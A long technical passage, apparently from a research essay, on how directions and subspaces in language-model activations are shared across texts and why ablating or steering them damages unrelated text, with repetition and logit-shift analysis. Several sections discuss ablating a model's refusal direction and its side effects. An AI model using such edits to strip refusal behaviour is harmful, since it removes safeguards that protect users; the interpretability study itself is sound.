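tailcalled suggested three reasons why there was not more structure. One was superposition, which could lead a model to spread its features over every dimension it has. Another was that the model may have learned general-purpose methods of reasoning that it applies to every text, and the experiment contains nothing that would test this. The remaining suggestion, that a direction has different meanings in different layers, has some independent support. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, a paper about shrinking models, first planned to use one set of principal directions for the whole network. They soon found that the activations at different blocks were not aligned, and computed a separate set for each block. A subspace that pools 32 layers is a mixture of all of these, and mixing would tend to hide what two texts share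 within a single layer.

In a comment under the post, tailcalled proposed separating shared directions from the rest by subtracting the projection onto the second text's subspace from the projection onto the first's (P₁ − P₂) and keeping the part with positive eigenvalues, which should be what only the first text uses. This works if every subspace is spanned by directions from one common perpendicular set. Otherwise, the eigenvalues include both the positive and negative sines of the principal angles between the subspaces. For random subspaces with the sizes of the meaning-of-life and relativity texts, 767 dimensions of the smaller subspace would be partly shared.

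### How many dimensions there are to share

How informative an overlap is depends on how many dimensions the model needs to behave normally. In the clipping test on Llama-3.1-8B from the previous section, attention writes needed 39.1% of dimensions and MLP writes needed 95.3%. Wang and colleagues ran the same test on the residual stream, which needed 96.9%. Attention writes also had a smaller share of singular values above a hundredth of the largest (74.7%) than MLP writes and the residual stream (both 100%).

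If two bodies of text each need about 3,900 of the 4,096 dimensions for their MLP writes, they must share at least 3,704. The overlap expected by chance is 3,713 and the maximum is 3,900, so almost any pair of texts would look alike. Attention writes need only about 1,600 dimensions, so two texts need not overlap at all. The overlap expected by chance is 625 and the maximum is 1,600. Comparing attention writes within a single layer would therefore have the best chance of showing whether two texts share directions. Because of a bug, tailcalled happened to select attention writes, but lost much of this advantage by pooling the layers.

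The number of dimensions a text uses also depends heavily on the criterion. Ordinary text uses nearly all of the space when use is measured by loss. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, measured variance on a narrow set of prompts. They gave six models short word tasks, such as supplying an antonym after five examples, then scaled every residual-stream vector to length 1, subtracted the mean and looked for principal directions. Just 30 directions, a tiny part of the space, held 40% to 90% of the variance.

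Even within those 30 directions, variance did not determine the model's answer. Lee and Vijayan changed the activations at one token by equal amounts along two sets of three directions. Along the directions in the first set, the answer's position was close to a linear function of the question's position. The second set contained the directions where this relation was weakest. Across four models and three tasks, changes along the first set altered the answer in at least 70% of trials, with one exception, and changes along the second altered it in at most 25%. The exception was Gemma 3 on a task about products and companies, where the rates were 9% and 6%.

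Different kinds of information can also occupy fairly small parts of the space. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) studies two groups of attention heads in Llama-2-7b, one that copies the meanings of words and one that copies their exact spelling. The researchers summed the weight matrices of 80 heads in each group and used the sum to transform activations before doing analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing. Accuracy reached 80% with the transformation for meaning, compared with 47% for the untransformed activations. Both transformations still worked when they kept only the 256 largest of 4,096 singular components. The paper does not report the overlap between the two sets of 256, which would be 16 by chance.

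Kim (2026), in *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA*, counted how many principal directions are needed to closely reconstruct the internal activations of each MLP block in Qwen3-8B. The profile of these counts across layers was almost identical for five English datasets and one Chinese one, with correlations of at least 0.94. However, similar counts are not evidence of shared directions, because two languages could need the same number of directions in every layer and still share no more of them than chance would produce.

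### Choosing directions on one corpus and testing on another

Researchers who compress language models have run an experiment that tailcalled did not. They find the principal directions on one body of text (the calibration corpus), delete the minor ones, and score the model on different text. If all texts relied on the same directions, the choice of calibration corpus would not affect the score.

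Ashkboos and colleagues compute the principal directions of the activations at each block and delete the smallest. They removed a quarter of the dimensions from Llama-2 7B and tested it on five question-answering benchmarks. Average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 55.5% after calibration on Wikipedia articles, and to 60.9% after calibration on Alpaca, a collection of instructions with answers. Using Alpaca therefore avoided 5.4 of the 13.5 points lost with Wikipedia. The 70-billion-parameter version lost less, falling from 76.6% to 69.8% with Wikipedia and 73.6% with Alpaca.

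Both choices still worked far better than deleting the columns with the smallest norm without first rotating to principal directions. When Ashkboos and colleagues tried that, perplexity (the exponential of the average surprise per token) on Wikipedia text rose into the thousands after only a few columns were deleted. This suggests that principal directions found on one corpus retain much of what the model needs to predict other text, although smallest-norm deletion is not a random control.

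*FLRC* (2025) fully cross-compares two corpora, Wikipedia articles from WikiText-2 and web pages from C4, on Llama-3.2-3B. It tests its own method against an older one, SVD-LLM, which decomposes each weight matrix and drops the components that matter least for the calibration text. It reports perplexity, which for the intact model is 7.81 on WikiText-2 and 11.33 on C4.

| Method and compression | Calibrated on WikiText-2: WikiText-2 | Calibrated on WikiText-2: C4 | Calibrated on C4: WikiText-2 | Calibrated on C4: C4 |
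|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-LLM, 10% | 14.72 | 48.03 | 38.01 | 29.63 |
| FLRC, 10% | 11.39 | 25.79 | 18.99 | 18.55 |
| SVD-LLM, 20% | 26.95 | 120.92 | 117.74 | 53.78 |
| FLRC, 20% | 19.12 | 58.92 | 42.92 | 27.41 |

Every model did better on a corpus when calibrated on that corpus. For SVD-LLM at 10% compression, the deletion adds 0.63 to the surprise per token on WikiText-2 when the calibration corpus matches, and calibrating on C4 instead adds another 0.95. On C4, the deletion adds 0.96 with matching calibration, and calibrating on the wrong corpus adds another 0.48. The mismatch therefore matters about as much as the deletion itself. At the same compression, the mismatch affects FLRC less, so the damage to other text depends on the method as well as on the directions the corpora share.

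These are percentages of parameters, and the cuts in dimension are much larger. A method that stores a square weight matrix as two thin factors must discard 55% of the matrix's rank to make it 10% smaller. That cut is comparable to the clip for the meaning-of-life text, but the method applies it to each weight matrix separately.

In *Different Prompts, Different Ranks*, Zhu, Mi and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the mismatch in LLaMA-7B. They tried every combination of calibration and test data from several datasets, and the model consistently did worse when the calibration and test datasets differed. The largest losses followed calibration on specialised text, such as MathQA's mathematics problems. They also measured how strongly each component of a weight matrix affects the model's output on different datasets. The top components mattered on every dataset, while the importance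 of the lower-ranked components depended heavily on the dataset. This fits the spectrum of the 1,291 texts, where some directions were in almost every subspace and others in only about half, though the two studies rank different things.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a small linear function to select components separately for each prompt. Prompts with similar activations received similar selections (rank correlation 0.78). This alone is weak evidence about which directions matter for a text, because a linear function tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. The selections also lowered perplexity on C4 from 15.84 to 14.18 at 20% compression with SVD-LLM. This is stronger evidence, and it shows that the best components differ somewhat from prompt to prompt.

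A single subspace can still serve several tasks if the calibration text covers them. *Swift-SVD* (2026) compared three ways to calibrate for seven common-sense benchmarks. Calibrating separately on each benchmark's examples gave the highest accuracy, one mixture of all seven came close, and general web text from C4 was clearly worse. If the seven tasks had needed unrelated directions, one set of the same size would have worked much less well for them.

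Averages over a corpus can hide damage to individual texts. Zhu and colleagues split WikiText-2 into passages of 2,048 tokens and measured perplexity on each one before and after compression. Perplexity rose by a similar amount on most passages but far more on a few, even though the intact model's perplexity on those few was not high.

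## Why removing a direction changes text unrelated to it

Compression deletes a large part of the space, so we would expect it to damage other text. Removing a single direction u seems much safer because, as the first section showed, it leaves any activation h perpendicular to u unchanged. For example, if u represents French, we would expect the activations of an English recipe to have no component along u, since the recipe contains no French. The edit should then leave them unchanged.

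The algebra is correct for one activation at a time. The edit leaves a whole text unchanged only if every activation it touches is perpendicular to u, because attention carries changes forward. If the third token's activation has a component along u, deleting that component changes the information attention passes from it to later tokens, even where their own activations are perpendicular to u.

### Components that arise by chance

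A random vector is almost never exactly perpendicular to a given direction. As in the overlap calculations, a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space contains on average k/d of a vector's squared length. In Llama-3-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.024% for one direction (a cosine of about 0.016) and 0.24% for ten. Tailcalled's experiment kept 1,886 dimensions and deleted the other 2,210. A random 2,210-dimensional subspace would contain 54%, but the deleted share was probably lower for attention writes, since the clip kept the directions in which they were largest.

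Removing a randomly chosen part of the activation space has very little effect when that part is less than 1% of the space. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) had eight language models predict the next word after 50,000 Wikipedia passages, with a few randomly chosen coordinates of the last layer's activations set to zero. For Llama-3-8B they chose 12 coordinates, or 0.3% of the space. Accuracy changed by at most 0.1% in every model.

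The overlaps that superposition makes unavoidable can be just as small on average, as in the earlier example, where the average cosine was about 0.015. Chance overlaps can therefore explain why clipping damages unrelated text, but they can't explain large damage from removing a single direction. Removing one direction does large damage only if the activations on unrelated text have a much larger component along it than a random vector would.

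### The mean that ordinary text shares

Activations from unrelated texts are not random relative to each other. They tend to point the same way, and the term for this in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) is anisotropy. Write μ for the average activation over ordinary text and δ for the amount by which a particular activation differs from it. Then

u·h = u·μ + u·δ

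The component of an activation x along a unit direction u is u·μ + u·(x − μ), where μ is the mean activation over ordinary text. The first term is the same for every text, and the second averages to zero over ordinary text. If u is even slightly aligned with μ, removing u therefore removes a nonzero constant from the model's activations on all text, including text unrelated to what u represents.

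How much a direction overlaps with the mean activation depends on how the researcher found it. The top singular directions of a text's activations overlap heavily with the mean unless the researcher subtracts it first. A more common method takes the difference between the average activation on texts that show a behaviour and the average on texts that do not. The common mean cancels completely only if both sets of texts have the same amount of it.

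In practice, the two sets of prompts often contain different amounts of the common mean. In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) used this method to find a refusal direction in eight chat models, taking activations after the last layer at the final token of 256 harmful and 256 harmless requests. The cosine between this direction and the common mean of the harmless requests was 0.02 to 0.13 in the four Qwen models and 0.32 to 0.47 in the two Llama and two Gemma models.

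Ordinary prompts have activations with a large component along the refusal direction. Their average cosine with it was −0.21 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.44 in Gemma-2-9B. Removing the direction therefore deletes, on average, at least 4% and 19% of the activations' squared length, respectively, compared with less than 0.03% for a random direction. Because the average component in Llama is negative, deleting it adds a positive multiple of the refusal direction, so an edit meant to remove refusal moves the activations of harmless prompts slightly towards it.

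Dang and Ngo found the same problem with directions for happiness, sadness, anger and fear, which they derived from short stories. They calculated how often removing a direction would change the model's first choice of next token. For the sadness direction in Gemma-2-9B, the choice changed at 19.0% of the sampled positions in sad stories and 21.6% in stories about the other three emotions. When they projected the common mean out of the direction before removing it, the rates fell to 5.0% and 3.9%. Most of the changes in both kinds of story had therefore come from removing something all the stories share.

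### Replacing a component with its average

Deleting a component sets it to zero, and zero is not a typical value if ordinary text has a large average component. The obvious repair is to set the component to that average instead:

h − (u·h)u + (u·μ)u

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, derive this formula, with μ as the average over texts that do not show the behaviour. They point out that the typical level of most behaviours in a model is not "none", and that typical activations are often far from the zero vector. Plain removal is the same as average replacement followed by steering with −(u·μ)u. This steering vector is the same for every text, including unrelated text, so the selectivity argument does not hold for plain removal.

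Suppose ordinary text has an average component of 10 along u, mostly between 9 and 11, and target text has 14. Setting everything to zero moves ordinary text by about 10. Setting everything to 10 moves it by at most about 1, and still erases the difference between the two kinds of text. In general, if we set the component to a constant c, the average squared change in ordinary activations is

variance of u·h + (u·μ − c)²

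This is smallest when c is the average, but the variance remains because any constant also erases the ordinary differences between texts.

Marshall and colleagues tested the formula on refusal in ten models. Plain removal and average replacement differed most clearly in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network. After plain removal, the model answered a request with strings of digits and word fragments, but after average replacement it answered the same request in fluent sentences. They inspected the activations and concluded that plain removal was too strong an edit in this model, unlike in Llama 2.

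Dang and Ngo measured the effect on ordinary text more systematically. They gave each model 100 everyday instructions and counted an answer as rewritten if its character-level similarity to the unedited answer was below one half. They compared plain removal, average replacement and a third method that removes only the part of u orthogonal to the mean.

| Model | Cosine of u with the mean | Rewritten by plain removal | Rewritten by average replacement | Rewritten with the mean projected out of u |
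|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.02 | 59% | 61% | 60% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.03 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.04 | 35% | 41% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.13 | 68% | 55% | 63% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.32 | 88% | 70% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 46% | 73% | 34% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.44 | 44% | 72% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.47 | 73% | 72% | 33% |

Projecting the mean out of the direction helped most where the direction overlapped most with the mean, as the explanation predicts. Average replacement was much less reliable. It helped in two models, but in both Llama models it changed many more answers than plain removal.

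The problem in the Llama models seems to come from computing the average on the wrong tokens. Dang and Ngo computed it at the last token of the prompt but applied the edit to every token the model generated. In Llama-3.1-8B, the replacement value was off by 0.21 on generated tokens, about the size of the average component at the last prompt token. Generated tokens therefore probably had almost no component along u before the edit. Plain removal would have barely changed them, but average replacement added a constant multiple of u to each one.

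An average is a neutral value only for the kind of text, and the positions in it, that it came from. Recomputing the average on generated text supports this. Dang and Ngo measured how selective an edit is by dividing the size of the average cosine on harmful requests by its size on ordinary generated text. For Llama-3.1-8B, this ratio was 3.2 with the original average, 14.8 with the recomputed one, and 28.3 with the mean projected out of u.

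The mean activation doesn't fully explain the changes either. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the direction overlaps little with the mean, yet every method changed about 60% of the answers. Changing one token near the beginning of an answer is enough to change the rest, and some models' answers change more easily than others'.

When another language model compared answers generated with and without the edits, it rated most pairs as ties. Only average replacement in Gemma-2-9B clearly lowered quality. The text of the answers changed far more than accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which moved by at most 0.7 percentage points under any of the three edits.

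Researchers must also choose a replacement value when they disable whole components of a model, such as attention heads. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives the usual objection to zeros, which is that they can give later components unusual inputs even if the deleted component was irrelevant to the task. In the paper's experiments, a reduced model had to keep more components to perform well when the others were replaced with zeros rather than averages. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) starts from the averages and adjusts them to minimise the model's loss.

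Replacing a unit's value with its average does not always do less damage than setting it to zero. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), image-recognition networks lost significantly less accuracy when the researchers used zeros. Perhaps zero was already a common value for those units, as it often is in such networks. The derivation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* is consistent with both outcomes. If a unit's value is 2 on true statements and 4 on false ones, zero is below both and acts as an exaggerated "true". Zero is neutral only if the two values are equally far from it on opposite sides.

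### Dimensions that every text needs

Some directions matter to almost all text for a reason other than the common mean. In many models, a few coordinates, called outlier dimensions, take extreme values on most inputs. Each coordinate axis is a direction, so an outlier dimension is an easily found direction along which activations have an unusually large component.

The common mean and the outlier dimensions are related but distinct. Dang and Ngo found that the mean's ten largest coordinates account for 35% of its squared length in Qwen2.5-7B and only 13% in Llama-3.1-8B. Yet of the two models, Llama was the one whose refusal direction had a large component along the mean.

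Macocco and colleagues found 12 outlier dimensions in the last layer of Llama-3-8B. Setting them to zero reduced the accuracy of next-word prediction from 49.2% to 41.8%, whereas setting 12 random dimensions to zero made almost no difference. When they kept only the 12 outliers, the model predicted 150 different tokens over 50,000 passages, compared with 8,034 before, and most of its predictions were very common tokens, such as "in", "and" and the comma.

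This suggests that the dimensions raise the scores of frequent words, which is a sensible default, and that the other dimensions outweigh them when the context calls for a rarer word. Deleting these dimensions raised the number of different tokens to 12,030, whereas keeping only them lowered it. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) had already connected outliers with word frequency in BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that fill in missing words.

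Large components were not always important. OPT-13B's four outlier dimensions are the most extreme of any model Macocco and colleagues examined, but zeroing them lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. Their contributions to the scores of the words they favour sum to nearly zero. Gemma-9B behaved similarly.

Other extreme values occur at only a few tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found individual values as large as 2,600 in LLaMA2-7B's residual stream, where the median size was 0.2. These massive activations appear in two fixed coordinates, at the first token of a text and at its first full stop or line break. Their values hardly depend on the text. The largest averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141.

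Sun and colleagues set four of these unusually large activations to zero in the second layer and let the model continue as usual. Perplexity on three collections of text became infinite, and average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 69% to 37%, close to guessing. Zeroing the same number of average-sized activations did no harm. Setting the four to their mean values didn't either, and perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47. Replacing them with their means works here because the values are nearly constant and the means were taken at the positions where these activations occur.

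The model seems to use massive activations as constants. In later layers, attention heads direct most of their attention to the tokens that contain them, and Sun and colleagues argue that this gives the heads a fixed default output. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the activations to one early layer, after which the residual stream carries them to later layers. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), small models with a separate, protected channel for their answers still developed massive activations inside that channel. This is evidence that the activations have a function and are not an accident of storing everything in one stream.

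Zeroing the massive activations damages some models far less than LLaMA2-7B. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) repeated the test on more models and found that perplexity rose greatly in some and changed little or not at all in others. The study found no reliable way to predict which models would be harmed. The size of the activations also varies between models. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

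Some ways of choosing a direction are therefore riskier than others. If the mean is not subtracted first, the top singular directions of any one text's activations are likely to include the outliers that the model needs to process all text. Projecting those directions out would damage the model's output on every text. Subtracting one group's average activation from another's is safer in this respect, because a value that is almost the same in both groups nearly cancels.

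### What later layers do with the deleted part

OPT's outliers show that the size of a component doesn't determine the damage from deleting it. We can separate the two with some calculus. Let y be any number that the rest of the model computes from an activation h, such as the log-probability of a particular next token. Let g be the gradient of y at h, the vector of rates at which y changes with each coordinate. A small change Δh in the activation changes y by about g·Δh. Projecting out u at this one place makes Δh equal to −(u·h)u, so

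change in y ≈ −(u·h)(g·u)

The first factor, u·h, is the text's component along u, which is the part that gets deleted. The second, g·u, is how strongly the output y depends on movement along u. Both must be nonzero for a side effect to occur. If a text has a component of 10 and g·u is 0.001, y changes by 0.01. If the component is only 0.5 but g·u is 0.4, y changes by 0.2, twenty times as much.

For a subspace with perpendicular unit vectors u₁ to u_k, the effect is the sum of k such products. These products can have different signs and cancel, as the contributions of OPT's outlier dimensions do. The overlap between two texts' subspaces is not enough to predict side effects, because it measures which directions the texts share but contains no information about g.

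The second factor can also be zero. According to *Which the Eye Fears* (2026), later layers do not shrink massive activations partly because some blocks do not read those coordinates. Changing the coordinates' values does not change the output of such a block. This seems to conflict with the collapse of LLaMA2-7B, but normalisation may reconcile the two. A huge coordinate makes up most of the vector's length, so deleting it makes all the other coordinates much larger after RMSNorm, and the blocks do read those.

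An experiment with sparse autoencoders also shows that how much activations vary along a direction is a poor guide to how much damage removing it does. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few feature directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined the 50 features whose deletion did the most harm in each of nine models. It split each feature's contribution into a part along the direction in which activations vary most and a part perpendicular to it, then deleted one part at a time. For Llama-3.1-8B, the increases in surprise per prediction added up to 0.14 for the parts along the main direction and 0.59 for the perpendicular parts. For GPT-2, they added up to 0.06 and 4.71. The experiment doesn't show whether the parts along the main direction were small or whether later layers ignored them.

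The formula is an approximation for small changes and can fail badly for large ones. After the last layer, RMSNorm removes the length of h, so rescaling h doesn't change the output, and g must be perpendicular to h. If u pointed exactly along h, the formula would therefore predict no change, even though removing u would delete the whole activation. Ordinary last-layer activations lie close to their common mean, so the formula is least reliable for directions most closely aligned with that mean.

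At the last layer we don't need the approximation, because only the normalisation and the unembedding matrix remain. Dang and Ngo derive the exact result of removing u:

new logits = τ × (old logits − √d · cos(h, u) · f)

Here f is a list with one number for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers depend on the direction and the model's weights but not on the text. The factor τ is 1/√(1 − cos²(h, u)), the same amplification derived for any deletion in the first section. It multiplies all logits equally, so it does not change which token has the highest logit. The formula correctly predicted the first token the edited models produced on 96.1% of prompts.

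The bracketed expression depends on the text only through the text's old logits and one cosine. Removing u at the last layer therefore changes the scores of the same words in every text, by an amount proportional to the cosine. The side effect on unrelated text is the intended effect at a different scale, sometimes with the opposite sign. For example, removing Llama-3.1-8B's refusal direction lowers the scores of words such as "I" and "cannot" on harmful requests and raises the score of "Here". On harmless prompts, the average cosine is about half as large and has the opposite sign, so these scores move the other way.

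Removing a direction at an earlier layer has a less simple effect, because later attention and MLP blocks process the change. Instead of the word list f, the effect then depends on a gradient that differs from text to text. Deriving this gradient exactly is hopeless, but one can estimate by experiment how later layers respond to a direction.

### Measuring the effects of 67 directions on each other

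Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment of this kind in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, though they added directions to the activations rather than projecting them out. They listed 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, empathy, use of analogies and detection of harmful intent, and found a direction for each by subtracting average activations. They added each direction at five strengths in a middle layer of Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B while the models answered 96 prompts.

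A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, rated every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each pair of behaviours, Ong and colleagues calculated how much the rating of the second changed as they steered more strongly along the direction for the first. They counted a direction as valid only if steering along it reliably changed its own behaviour. In the three models, 52, 52 and 47 directions met this criterion.

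Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 per direction. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths. The strongest in Gemma-3-4B was a 1.09-point increase in initiative, caused by steering towards clear explanations of policies. Some directions were much more selective than others. In the same model, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed nine.

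Random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so the effects don't come from disturbing the model in general. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which answers became either wordier and more helpful in tone or more terse. A direction that makes answers more elaborate will raise the ratings for examples, explanations and initiative together. But roughly half of the significant effects changed little when the researchers took this pattern out.

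In 18% to 26% of the pairs where each behaviour significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

No measure of similarity between two directions could predict this asymmetry, since the cosine of A with B is the same as the cosine of B with A. Ong and colleagues tried the cosine and several refinements of it, and the best explained at most 23% of the variance in effects on held-out behaviours. A low cosine with the refusal direction did not reliably indicate a small effect on refusal, although some researchers use it as a sign that steering is safe.

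In terms of the formula above, steering with strength α changes an output by about α(g·u), and g belongs to the affected behaviour. The thoroughness direction can raise an output that depends on it while the uncertainty direction lowers another. Ong and colleagues built their forecasts in this way. From ordinary, unsteered answers, they fitted a matrix W that predicts activations a few layers later from those at the steered layer. They also fitted a vector r for each behaviour that predicts its rating from the later activations. For a steering direction v, the forecast is

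r·(Wv)

The forecast is g·v, where g = Wᵀr is a linear estimate of the gradient. Swapping the two behaviours gives a different value, so the forecast can depend on their order.

For the tenth of effects predicted to be largest, the method gave the correct sign 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was less good at ranking effects by size. The correlation between predicted and measured rankings was 0.27 to 0.39, which was better than the plain cosine in every test but far from accurate. A better way to find the largest effects was to identify which behaviours are easily changed by any steering. The affected behaviour alone accounted for 34% to 49% of the variance in effect size, compared with 5% to 15% for the steered behaviour alone.

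The ratings are less certain than these percentages suggest. A second model largely agreed with the first, but when one of the authors checked 15 of the behaviours by rating a sample of answers, agreement met their preset standard on only four.

The response of later layers, g·u, carries over from these results to removal, but the frequency of side effects does not, because removal multiplies that response by −(u·h), which varies between texts and can be zero. A direction with many side effects under steering could have few when removed, if u·h is close to zero on other text. But if the direction overlaps substantially with the common mean, u·h is roughly the same for every text, and removing the direction amounts to steering against it at a strength set by the mean. Ong and colleagues could choose their steering strengths, and they kept to those at which the answers stayed coherent.

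## How edited models fall into repetition and lose coherence

Ablation can make a model's writing incoherent in at least four ways, which may have different causes. The model can make grammatical errors while staying on the subject, as Llama-3-8B did when it was clipped to one text's subspace and wrote "We is the meaning of life". It can drift off the subject in grammatical sentences, for example when an answer about baking bread turns into one about banks. It can also repeat a phrase endlessly, or repeat one common word, as two of the clipped models did with "The".

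Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, give loops an exact definition. A text has a cycle of length n if, from some position T onwards, every token equals the token n places later:

wₜ = wₜ₊ₙ for all t ≥ T

"The The The" repeats in a cycle of one token, and a repeated eight-token sentence has a cycle of eight. Generated texts are finite, so studies need a cut-off for how much repetition makes a text repetitive. *Repetition Neurons* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2024) counts a text as repetitive if the same ten tokens occur three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens.

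Unedited models also get stuck repeating themselves. Mahaut and Franzon prompted an unedited Pythia model with the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences. With greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest logit, the model repeated itself on 82% of the prompts. Repetition after an ablation is therefore evidence of a side effect only if the intact model repeats itself less often on the same prompts with the same decoding method.

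### Writes that no longer cancel

When the clip kept between about 300 and 1,500 dimensions, Llama-3-8B's writes grew enormously, possibly because clipping had stopped some writes from cancelling others. Normalisation would turn such growth into bad text by shrinking the part of the residual stream that depends on the context. Suppose this part has length 10, and the rest of the stream is a perpendicular write v that a later block would normally cancel. If v also has length 10 and is not cancelled, rescaling the sum to length 1 leaves the context part with length 0.71. If v grows to 100, the context part shrinks to 0.10, and the next block receives almost the same vector whatever the context. If v also points the same way at every position and reaches the last layer, the model will predict almost the same token every time.

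This could produce loops of a single word, but the clipped models' sample outputs are weak evidence for it. The model clipped to the meaning-of-life subspace kept 1,886 dimensions, and with about that many, its writes on the source text had returned to normal size. The writes may have grown again once the model began generating different text, but the experiment did not measure them then.

Removing what some neurons write to the residual stream can also make a model too confident. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a few neurons in the last MLP block of GPT-2 Small. These neurons write almost entirely into about 12 of the model's 768 dimensions, which the unembedding matrix multiplies by nearly zero, so they barely change any logit directly. But they increase the norm of the residual stream, and the final normalisation then shrinks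 everything else in it. This moves the logits closer together and makes the model's prediction less certain. The researchers found similar neurons in several other models, including LLaMA2 7B.

Some of these neurons are especially active in repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 passages of 100 tokens, each written twice in a row. During the second copy, they kept individual neurons from rising above their average level in the first. For one neuron, this reduced the entropy of the model's predictions (how widely it spreads probability over tokens) by up to 70%. An ablation that removed this neuron's output would presumably make the model more certain that a repetition will continue, and so less likely to leave a loop. However, the researchers used fixed text and did not measure how often the model loops when generating its own.

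### A fixed shift in the logits

An edit after the last layer has a simpler effect. The previous section quoted an exact formula for it, which takes only a few lines to derive. The model normalises its final vector h, multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, and applies the unembedding matrix. With G for the diagonal matrix of scales and W for the unembedding matrix, this is

logits(h) = √d · WGh / ‖h‖

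Projecting out a unit direction u replaces h with h′ = h − (u·h)u. The matrices act on each term separately, so

logits(h′) = √d · (WGh − (u·h) WGu) / ‖h′‖

Let c = (u·h)/‖h‖, the cosine of the angle between h and u. By Pythagoras, ‖h′‖ = ‖h‖√(1 − c²). Substituting this gives

logits(h′) = (logits(h) − √d · c · WGu) / √(1 − c²)

WGu is the fixed word list that the previous section called f. The text changes only its multiplier, c. If c keeps the same sign and about the same size across positions, the edit raises the scores of the same tokens at every step. This happens when u overlaps strongly with the common mean.

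Dividing by √(1 − c²) moves the logits further apart, just as lowering the sampling temperature does, because the logits are divided by the temperature before the softmax. If the deleted component made up half of the squared length (c² = 0.5), a temperature of 0.6 would act like one of 0.42, and the model would choose the most probable token more often.

This example uses a vocabulary of three tokens, "the", "cat" and "sat", with WGu = (−1, 0, 1) and s = √d · c. It leaves out the division, which does not affect which token has the highest logit. Subtracting s times WGu raises the logit of "the" by s, leaves "cat" unchanged and lowers "sat" by s. The table gives the three logits in that order, with the token that has the highest logit.

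| Step | No shift | s = 1 | s = 1.75 | s = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0: the | 3, 1, −1: the | 3.75, 1, −1.75: the | 4.5, 1, −2.5: the |
| 2 | 1, 3, 0: cat | 2, 3, −1: cat | 2.75, 3, −1.75: cat | 3.5, 3, −2.5: the |
| 3 | 0, 1, 3: sat | 1, 1, 2: sat | 1.75, 1, 1.25: the | 2.5, 1, 0.5: the |

With a small shift, the model still writes "the cat sat". At a shift of 1.75 it writes "the cat the", which is broken grammar, and at 2.5 it writes "the the the", which is repetition. The same edit can therefore cause two of the four kinds of incoherence at different strengths. For simplicity, the table keeps the unshifted logits fixed, but in a real model, writing "the" at step 2 would change the logits at step 3.

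Dang and Ngo report that text collapses into repetition once the shift outweighs the spread of the model's own logits.

The same algebra applies to a subspace with projection matrix P, where the subtracted term is √d · WGPh/‖h‖. This term is close to a fixed list only if the deleted part, Ph, points in roughly the same direction at every position. That is plausible for a few directions near the common mean, but much less so for the 2,210 dimensions that the meaning-of-life clip deleted. The clip also acted in every layer, so a fixed shift after the final layer can explain at most part of what the clipped models wrote.

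### Why common words win

Nothing in the derivation requires the winning token to be a common one. The reason it so often is seems to lie in how models represent word frequency. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, looked for a vector p for which Wp comes as close as possible to the logarithm of each token's frequency in a large collection of text. One such vector reproduced the frequencies well in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models. They then split the normalised final vector into a multiple of p, written λp, and a perpendicular remainder. Because logits add and probabilities multiply, this gives

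probability of a token ∝ (its frequency)^λ × (a factor from the remainder)

λ measures how much influence word frequency has through p, from none at λ = 0 to full influence at λ = 1. In Llama models, λ was high at the start of a Wikipedia passage and then fell. It stayed high when Liu and colleagues shuffled the tokens, and jumped back up when they spliced in a different article. Models therefore rely more on word frequency when the context contains little usable information.

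Clipping could raise λ without adding anything along p. Suppose the final vector has a component of 3 along p and a remainder of length 4, which normalisation turns into 0.6 and 0.8 (ignoring the learned scale). If clipping removes half of the remainder's squared length and leaves the component along p intact, normalisation instead gives 0.73 and 0.69. This shifts probability from the words that the context favoured to common words. A component that every text shares has a good chance of surviving a clip, because it contributes to the writes of whichever text supplies the subspace. Whether it survived in the clipped Llama models is unknown.

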